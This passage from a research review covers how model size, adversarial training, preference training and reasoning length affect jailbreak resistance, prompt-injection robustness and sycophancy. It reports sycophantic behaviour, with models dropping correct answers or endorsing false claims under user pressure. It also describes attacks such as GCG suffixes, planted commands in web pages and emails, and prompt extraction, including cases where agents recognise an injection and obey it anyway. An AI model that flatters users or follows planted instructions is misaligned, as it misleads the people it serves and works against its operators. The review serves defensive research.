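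The RLHF models were trained against the same kind of scoring model that later rated them, so their ratings may have improved more than their behaviour. Larger RLHF models were also trained with larger scoring models, so the experiment varied two sizes at once. The workers' ratings don't rely on a scoring model, but they are noisy enough that a modest effect of model size could easily have gone unnoticed. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

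Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack at every size. Its scores stayed flat as models grew and matched those of RLHF at 52 billion parameters, so by this measure a 2.7-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling was roughly as safe as the largest RLHF model. Ganguli and colleagues thought that these models often resisted attacks by being evasive, which makes the result less impressive. Still, it shows that a developer can make a small model much harder to attack without making it larger.

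Differences between developers can also outweigh differences in size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 18.4% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 62.0% against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

### Safety classifiers

Developers also train separate classifiers solely to detect harmful requests before they reach an assistant. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that larger models did worse in two families of these classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's LlamaGuard-3. The test had 935 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 510 benign ones.

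| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts misjudged | Difference, in points | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 5.7% | 39.2 | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 28.1 | 54.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 57.6% | 35.9% | 21.7 | 59.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 19.1 | 48.4% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because almost two thirds of the prompts were harmful. A classifier that blocked everything would score 64.7%, better than all four. The small LlamaGuard comes out ahead mainly because it blocks far more prompts of both kinds, including over a third of the benign ones. Its lead over the large version shrinks to less than three points if the score is instead the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of benign prompts blocked.

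ShieldGemma is a better counterexample, since the smaller version caught more harmful prompts with only slightly more false alarms. But this result is fragile. The smaller version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions, a much larger difference than the one between the two sizes. On 145 new prompts written for the study, the larger version was ahead by 29.7% to 27.6%, well within the margin of error. These results give no reason to think that a larger classifier is safer, and they are only weak evidence that a smaller one is.

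### How the adversarial training worked

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the FAR.AI study, co-author Adam Gleave explains that the team turned to adversarial training because making models bigger had helped so little. They started with the classifiers they had already tested and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack the current version of the model and add 200 attacked examples to the pool, each with its correct label.
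2. Put together 1,000 training examples from the pool and the original 20,000 clean ones. The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The attacked share grows by 200 a round until it reaches 800 in the fourth, and then stays there.
3. Train the model on these examples.
4. Save a copy of the model for later testing, and start again.

From the fifth round on, the pool holds more attacked examples than a round can use, so the procedure prioritises recent ones and those that are hardest for the model. The GCG attack also gets stronger, increasing from 8 improvement steps in the early rounds to 64, because a model that has been through several rounds would resist the early version almost every time. Training continues to include clean examples so that the model can still do its original task. Accuracy without an attack usually held steady or improved.

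On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The improvement also held when GCG ran for twice as many steps as in the strongest version used in training.

This is strong evidence that training can create robustness that size does not. A Pythia model with a few million parameters can learn to withstand an attack that previously succeeded almost every time, without becoming more generally capable. However, the result applies to two-way classification under a known attack, and a chatbot can fail in far more ways.

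### Fewer examples, more computing

Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more computation, because each example takes more to process. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (fragments of text) operations, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times as much computation per example. Suppose a small model needs 20 rounds and one ten times larger needs only 5. The larger model trains on a quarter as many examples but uses two and a half times as much computation, even before counting what is needed to find the attacks.

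A larger model learns more from each example, which matters most when people have to write the attacks and examples are scarce. If a program generates the attacks, a developer can train a small model on more examples and still use less compute overall.

Larger models were more robust after adversarial training partly because they started out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so larger models that began ahead kept their lead but did not extend it. This complicates the idea that ability determines how well a model can learn resistance. If ability multiplied the effect of training, the gap between large and small models should have widened.

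### Attacks that the training did not cover

Attackers don't have to use the attack that a model was trained against. Training against GCG also protected models of every size about equally well from BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random strings gave much less protection from GCG. It lowered the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75% in small models, and by less in large ones. The researchers suspect that small models learned something simple about odd endings that was less useful to larger models.

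Model size made more difference when the attack string wasn't at the end of the text, where it had always been in training. When the string came 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty mattered too. The smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the new position on Spam but not on Harmless, which is a much harder task.

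When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it was expensive, but the result held at every size. Larger models seem to learn a somewhat more general rule from the same attacks, such as ignoring a strange string near the end, but they don't learn to ignore strange strings wherever they appear.

Differences between kinds of attack can matter even more than position. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways and tested each version against several attacks. Training on word swaps cut the success rate of similar swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but the rate for inserted sentences only fell from 2.33% to 2.04%. Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.03%, but swaps still worked 92.0% of the time. Combining several kinds of training brought the rates to 64.7% for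 swaps and 0.03% for inserted sentences. Robustness to one kind of attack largely did not carry over to the other, so the model had to learn each separately.

### Attack costs and defence costs

Attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the computing power an attacker uses. If *p* is the success rate and *A* is the attacker's computing, the relationship is roughly

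log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* log *A* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. With *a* = 1, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with ten times the computing, and about 50% with a hundred times. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, so extra spending bought less. There were exceptions, including BEAST on Spam, where extra spending helped more against larger models.

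A weak attack can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested this on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search query, by making small random edits to irrelevant documents. Adversarial training cut the ASR from 72% to 9% when the search for the best edits was modest, but only from almost 100% to 78% when the search was more thorough.

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does to maintain that success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker can maintain it by less than doubling their compute.

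Suppose the slope is 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration. When the defender doubles their resources, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as many. The defender has to use four times the resources to make the attacker double theirs, and a hundred times the resources to make the attacker use ten times as many.

The plot compares the compute needed to attack one input with the compute for a whole training run, which protects the model on every input. Its slope therefore doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. An attacker who needs a new string for each of 1,000 inputs uses 1,000 times the plotted amount, although one who finds a string that works on many inputs uses much less per input. In one Spam experiment, adversarial training took about as much compute as ten attacks on single emails, and it cut the success rate of such attacks from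 50% to under 10%.

The researchers still think size could eventually favour the defender. Larger models take more compute to train and to attack, and in their data the compute needed for attacks rose faster. For example, if a larger model takes ten times as much compute to train and twenty times as much to attack, the defender's position has improved by a factor of two, even if the slope for each model is still below 1. After enough such steps, attacking a model would take more compute than defending it.

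This extrapolation assumes that a trend measured on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters continues in much larger models, and that attackers keep using methods that the training covered. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack string moved to a new position, and a better attack algorithm could reduce the compute an attacker needs at any model size. The defender could need less compute too, since Howe and colleagues note that there are more efficient ways than GCG to find attacks for training. They also point out that more capable models are more attractive targets, so attackers may be willing to spend more on attacking them.

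## Sycophancy: how size and training affect yielding to users

A user can often move a model off a correct answer just by stating a different opinion. Studies since 2022 have disagreed about whether larger models yield more or less to this pressure. Part of the reason is that a model may keep its answer either because its initial confidence in the answer was high or because the pressure had little effect on it.

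### Early evidence that sycophancy grew with size

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger Anthropic models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated users' opinions more often. Preference training did not reduce this and sometimes increased it. Wei, Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). The questions were about politics, philosophy and language research, and had no correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

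One possible explanation, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is that larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, just as they are better at understanding a planted command.

A question with no correct answer is a weak test of resistance, so the researchers also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected the sums almost every time, but models of every size tended to agree when the user said a sum was correct.

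The remedy was extra training on synthetic data. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. They also removed claims that the model misjudged when no user gave an opinion, because a model that can't judge a claim correctly can't learn that the user's opinion doesn't affect the answer.

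After this training, models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger ones also rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user agreed with them, although the training data contained no mathematics. But the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum. Wei, Huang and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing. Although greater size had made sycophancy worse, it also seemed to make the training more effective.

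These results are dated, since PaLM is several generations old and even in 2023 the researchers saw little sycophancy in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

### Truth margin and manipulation sensitivity

The most detailed recent study of size is by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. It covers 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *b*, and the researchers read the probability that the model gave to each. The model's preference for the truth is

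*S* = log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*b*).

At *S* = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at *S* = 1 the correct one is about 2.7 times as likely. The truth margin, *S*₀, is the value of *S* before any pressure. If *S*ₜ is the value under a manipulation *t*, the shift is

Δ*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ − *S*₀.

A negative shift moves the model towards the wrong answer, and its size measures the model's sensitivity to manipulation. A model that initially preferred the correct answer flips when *S*ₜ falls below zero, which happens when the drop, −Δ*S*ₜ, is greater than *S*₀.

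A larger model can therefore move further and still keep the right answer, as in this invented example:

| Model | Truth margin | Shift | Margin under pressure | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | falls from 73% to 38% |
| Large | 6.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | falls from 99.8% to 88% |

Only the small model flips, although the user moved the large one more than twice as far. To compare two models, the study splits the difference between them into two parts:

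difference in *S*ₜ = difference in *S*₀ + difference in Δ*S*ₜ.

Here the large model ends up 2.5 ahead. It gains 5.0 from its larger truth margin and loses 2.5 because the pressure moves it further. Flip rate alone would make it look less responsive to pressure, but it flips less only because its truth margin is larger.

Truth margin is closer to a capability because it depends partly on what a model knows, while sensitivity is closer to a disposition. This distinction is imperfect because training can make a model more confident in its answers without teaching it new facts.

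*SyPS* (2026) reports a similar separation in social situations. Some models affirm the user under almost any framing. Others start out only moderately sycophantic but change their judgement when the user seeks validation or applies emotional pressure.

### Thirteen kinds of pressure

De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which a model preferred the correct answer before any pressure and produced it unprompted at least once in 20 tries. They then applied 13 manipulations, eight of which endorsed the wrong answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers that flipped.

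| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The prompt offers money for it | 33% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| The user suggests it but is very unsure | 17% |

The other five manipulations gave social context, such as the user's claim to be a professor, without endorsing an answer. They flipped less than 1% of answers, so the effect comes from the endorsement, not the user's status alone.

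### Instruction tuning at different sizes

For each model, the researchers used the flip rate under the most damaging manipulation. They compared 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version was more robust in 17. Of the six exceptions, five had at most 4 billion parameters, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

Tuning clearly helped models above 7 billion parameters, but it helped some smaller models and hurt others. The worst-case flip rate typically fell by 9 percentage points in the small models it helped and rose by 42 points in those it hurt.

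Across all pairs, tuning reduced the overall flip rate on identical items from 23.3% to 16.3%. It did so by making models surer of the truth, raising the truth margin by a median of 10.75. Tuned models also moved further under pressure, by a median of 2.67, but this mostly reflects their more extreme probabilities. After adjusting for how widely each model's margins vary, the researchers found no clear difference in sensitivity to pressure between base and tuned models. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer may be an exception, since tuning seems to have made them more sensitive even after the adjustment.

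How much tuning helped also depended on the kind of pressure. It cut the flip rate by 9.1 points when users stated beliefs and by 6.3 when someone else endorsed the wrong answer, but by only 0.7 when the pressure was a bribe. Under bribery, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, but gave up 301 that the base models had kept.

The next table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. Positive numbers mean the larger model did better. All the numbers are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly.

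| Advantage of the larger model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| From its truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| From its sensitivity to pressure | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

Larger instruction-tuned models flipped less often than smaller ones. Among base models, flip rates showed no clear trend with size, even though the larger model had the higher margin under pressure in 81% of comparisons. Size strengthened base models' preference for the truth, but this mostly reduced flips only with instruction tuning.

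This is some of the best evidence that ability and training work together, but it comes from released models, whose training recipes may differ with size. The comparison of base and tuned models also uses only 87 distinct questions, each with two possible answers.

De Marez and colleagues point out a possible drawback of relying on truth margin. Developers sometimes train models to be less overconfident, which could shrink the margin that helps keep the models from yielding to users, and accuracy scores would not reveal the loss.

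Greater knowledge does not always make a model less sycophantic, either. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared each model's performance across six languages. Models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate. This may be because a model that understands a language better is also more influenced by what the user says in it. Six languages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

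### How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic if the reward model, which scores its responses, favours agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. Training multiplies the probability of each response *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*(*y*):

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

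where β is how strongly the training favours high rewards.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing always scores one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If correcting the user scores one point more instead, the rate falls to about 8%.

In general, the change in the rate of agreement is

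*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is the original rate, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(β*r*) for agreeing and correcting responses, and *Z* is the average over all responses. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model almost never agreed in the first place. In the example, a model that started at 1% would rise only to 2.7%. A model that is sure of the facts therefore has some protection during training as well as in use.

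The bias can come from the people who judge the responses. If they tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief over ones that correct it, the reward model learns to prefer agreement too. This tendency depends on the average log-odds of their preferences across pairs, not on how many pairs each side wins. For example, if 55% of judges prefer the agreeing response in each of nine pairs and 95% prefer the correction in a tenth, the log-odds of preferring agreement total 1.8 for the first nine pairs and −2.9 for the tenth, so the judges favour correction overall.

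Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism and shows that optimising for human preferences doesn't have to increase sycophancy. The net effect depends on the balance between the two groups of prompts. Sycophancy rose overall in the one model they compared before and after preference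 training.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The proposal includes a proof that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but no test in training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a response endorses a view only by implication.

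### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Preference training can amplify only what a model already does, so it matters how sycophantic models are before it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models to released ones. Like De Marez and colleagues, they separately measured how sure a model was and how far a claim moved it. They found that how sycophantic the models were before preference training depended on when the user spoke.

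Base models already deferred to a claim placed before the question. They ranked sources much as the released models did, for example giving a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the base and released versions agreed on which had more influence. Part of this influence isn't deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

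When the user objected to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when it had been just as sure of them. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of.

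Models yielded even more often when the user named a wrong answer. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the question, post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they knew the answer to. When the user wrote the same sentence in reply to the model's answer, they switched on 61 to 100%. Several models gave up the answers they were most sure of almost as often as those they were least sure of. A large truth margin, which protected models in De Marez and colleagues' single-message tests, may therefore protect them little in a conversation.

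The training recipe affected how sycophantic the models were. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its most confident answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example responses was the most sycophantic when the user simply objected, and preference training then reduced sycophancy. In OLMo 2, sycophancy increased at every training stage. Preference training therefore does not always make models more sycophantic.

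Size made little difference in this study. Yao and colleagues repeated some tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models were barely more confident in their answers. De Marez and colleagues did find a gain with size, but they started from much smaller models, so most of the gain may occur below 7 billion parameters.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 saved versions and found that yielding to objections usually began before post-training. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after an objection than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus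 8B, it stayed low until instruction tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between base model and release, the difference typically changed by 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others.

This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the tests differ. A model may give up a verdict that someone else wrote for it more easily than a fact it has learned. Also, some base models are now trained on a lot of instruction data, so comparing base and tuned models no longer cleanly isolates the effect of tuning.

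Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions a released model would yield on. For Tülu 3 8B, they first accounted for the model's behaviour without pressure. Using the behaviour of its previous version then removed 85% of the remaining error, while using that of a model other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same base can yield equally often overall but on different questions.

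### Pressure against evidence in the prompt

Truth margin in these tests comes mainly from what a model learned in training. A developer might instead try to protect a model by putting the evidence in the prompt. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The models rated the scientific confidence behind 770 claims from US climate assessments as very high, high, medium or low. The user then argued for a rating far from the official one.

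Accuracy did not rise steadily with size. When the user said that researchers disagreed with the official rating and the prompt contained no evidence, the Gemma-3 models scored 54.2% at 270 million parameters, 0% at 1 and 4 billion, and 26.9% at 12 billion. Qwen2.5 scored 0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion.

The smallest Gemma model's score probably doesn't reflect real resistance. The model scored exactly the same without pressure, and a model that always answered "high" would score 53.9%, because that is the official rating for 415 of the 770 claims. It may have answered "high" regardless of the claim or what the user said. Without that model, the scores in both families look more like they improve with size from a very low start.

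Adding evidence to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 7.4% to 56.5% with a full explanation of the official rating. Gemma-3 12B fell from 26.9% to 11.7% when the prompt included the evidence and a list of research gaps, then rose to 47.3% when the prompt also explained the rating. The gaps may have given the model a reason to side with the user. Users still got models to change many answers even with the full explanation, which often made the correct rating easy to find.

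The link between ability and resistance is clearer in mathematics. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove false theorems and found that those better at mathematics were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.68. Resisting requires recognizing that the theorem is false, which takes mathematical skill. But skill did not guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fifth-highest score for solving problems and the highest rate of sycophancy.

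### Reinforcement learning on small models

Small models can learn to resist pressure from users, but results vary widely between models. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained five models with 3 to 4 billion parameters without giving them correct answers. Each model answered every true-or-false question 64 times while a user pressed a view on the model. Each time, it also predicted how many people would answer "true".

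Each response earned one reward for giving an answer that was more common than the responses had predicted, and another for accurately predicting how common each answer would be. Suppose 60% of responses answer "false" but the predicted share is 50%. Each "false" answer earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, while each "true" answer earns log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The researchers proved that, under idealised assumptions and with enough responses, honest answers earn more on average than answers that copy the user, but they did not prove that training will always make a model more honest.

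For SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three other models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, showed no significant improvement on this test. Phi-3-mini improved, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions longer on average, but the increase was statistically significant for only three.

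A useless model can also have a low flip rate. When the researchers dropped the reward for accurate predictions, SmolLM3 learned to give the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, but it is right only about half the time.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried the 2023 synthetic-data remedy on SmolLM3. It reduced flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, although it needed correct answers to train on. The same kind of training had failed on an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model. So, at least on a test of 100 simple questions, a small model can learn this kind of resistance if it can already distinguish true claims from false ones.

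### Resisting users and resisting hostile instructions

Resistance to a user's opinion and resistance to a hostile instruction are probably different traits. Truth margin helps only when the model knows a fact that the user disputes. A planted command to forward an email doesn't dispute any fact, so knowing more facts gives no direct protection against it. The right response also differs, because a model should change its answer when a user offers a good argument but should not take orders from a web page, however well written.

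In practice, the two can be hard to separate. The users in Koneru and colleagues' tests disagreed with the official rating and also told the model to rate the claim to match their own view, so a model that gave in may have been following an instruction.

Comparisons across models suggest at most a weak link between capability and resistance to manipulation. *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared safety benchmarks with general capability, found that more capable models did better against fixed adversarial attacks but worse on sycophancy. Capability correlated only weakly with resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. If these tests all measured one trait, their results should have changed with capability in the same way. The models in that comparison are now old, and its sycophancy result conflicts with BrokenMath's. This conflict suggests that the relationship between capability and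 sycophancy probably depends on the test.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.36 between sycophancy and failures to refuse properly, so one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests and still flatter users. On a scale from 1 to 5, sycophancy averaged 3.27 when users wanted their egos flattered and 1.72 when they proposed something unethical.

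Experiments that change a model's training are more informative. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma and Gemini models to treat a prompt the same way with or without a misleading addition. One version of the training teaches the model to give the same response it gave to the clean prompt, and the other teaches it to match its internal activity on the clean prompt. Both reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but training on responses worked better against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on responses and 38.1% after training on internal activity. The model trained on responses also answered fewer harmless requests, 75.5% compared with 88.3%.

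One training method can thus help with both problems, but a method's success against sycophancy doesn't predict its success against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues trained models separately for each problem, so their results don't show whether training a model to resist one also helps it resist the other.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that training Gemma-3 27B only on responses to jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy improved resistance to jailbreaks when the method matched activity in one part of each network layer. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of resistance have something in common, perhaps a general ability to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt.

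But the transfer depended on the method, and training against one problem could make another worse. When Gautam and colleagues used internal activity to train the model to stay stable after a user repeatedly rejected its work, the model became less stable and also worse at refusing harmful requests.

These experiments compare sycophancy with jailbreaks, and in both the pressure comes from the user. They don't test whether a model that has learned to resist users also ignores instructions planted in emails and web pages. Testing that would require training one group of models to resist user pressure and another to ignore planted instructions, then testing each group on both.

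## Reasoning, and the gap between recognising an attack and resisting it

A reasoning model can check an instruction against its rules before it answers. It can write out what the user asked for, that a command came from a web page, and that the command therefore has no authority. A model that answers immediately has little chance to do this. If resistance works this way, longer reasoning should make a model harder to manipulate even when its size and training stay the same.

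Reasoning can provide only part of what a model needs to resist attacks, though. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) say that a model must separate the parts of its input, have rules that cover the case, know those rules, and apply them to attacks unlike anything in its training. They tested only whether reasoning helps with the last of these. Developers have to supply the rules another way, such as in the prompt or through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules.

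### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's models

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much each model reasoned and did no adversarial training for the tasks, so differences between reasoning levels can't come from size or training.

In the simplest tasks, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked block of text that the model was supposed to ignore. An attacker used the block to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also cut the success rate of indirect injection to zero in most settings. In those tasks, the model answered questions using a web page that contained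 planted commands.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the average barely differed among the three levels in between, ranging from 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

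When an attacking model could rephrase a harmful request however it liked, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how much the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the test. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which the target model's policy allowed, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps against well-disguised requests.

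Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, at every level except the lowest. Some models got stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult cases might also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. Attackers could also make a model reason less, which worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

In some of the mathematics tasks, attacks at first succeeded more often as models reasoned more. The attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, and a model that barely reasoned could not produce it. Here too, *f*, the share of planted instructions a model can carry out, rises before resistance does.

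The researchers acknowledge that they tested few tasks and a limited range of reasoning, mostly with artificial rules that left no room for interpretation. For harmful requests, they relied on what the models had learned in safety training. The results therefore show that reasoning can help a model apply a rule it already has, but they don't show that reasoning would lead a model without safety training to refuse.

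### Longer reasoning in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a limit on reasoning length, ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for a final answer. If it finished early, they prompted it to continue.

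The 32-billion-parameter model QwQ ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Longer reasoning also helped against prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make a model reveal a secret in its instructions. QwQ kept the secret in about 60% of cases at the lowest limit and 80% at the highest. Reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

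Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. Reasoning may also have helped more against injections because those prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, which gave them an explicit rule to check against. Refusing a harmful request depends more on what training has taught the model. Some of the gain on the other tests may also have come from giving models room to finish, since a 100-token limit can cut a model off before it has restated the task.

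These results are based only on the final answer. When the researchers also checked the reasoning for unsafe or secret content, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series, robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each extra token is another chance to produce such content. If the risk is 0.01% per token, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

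How much this matters depends on the attack. If a secret appears in visible reasoning, it has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. But an attacker who wanted to change the answer has failed if the model works through a planted instruction in its reasoning and still leaves it out of the answer.

Hidden reasoning is still a risk if the model can use tools while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues simulated such tools, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Tools also bring outside text into the reasoning, and Yang and colleagues found that thoughts inserted there could divert a model.

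### Reasoning depends on earlier training

Longer reasoning may mainly help models that training has already made robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that accept images. Each image contained a line of text, and the attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat that text. Some prompts included a rule that text in the image must not influence the answer.

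The table shows the model's loss on the attacker's text after 300 rounds of adjustment. Here a higher loss means a more robust model.

| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule gave a clear benefit only to the model with extensive adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the computation a model used to answer, and report that model size did not explain it. Their explanation is that a model must understand an attacked image well enough to follow instructions about it before a rule can help. This requirement may matter less for text planted in an email, which even a model without adversarial training can usually read correctly.

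Reasoning can also help the attacker. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen-Flash raised the attack success rate in nearly every scenario. The paper attributes this to the model becoming better at carrying out planted goals but no better at detecting them.

### Recognising a planted instruction and following it anyway

A model can identify an attack while reasoning and still do what the attacker wants. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They tested Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They selected 634 points at which the model had just read planted text, and had GPT-5.4 judge the model's reasoning and next action.

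In 30.9% of cases, the model never considered the risk in its reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognised the risk but did not defend itself successfully. In the remaining 22.1%, it rejected the planted instruction and acted safely. The cases came from the hardest attack settings, so these rates are not typical. Still, the model often failed despite noticing the risk, and more time to notice it would not have helped in those cases.

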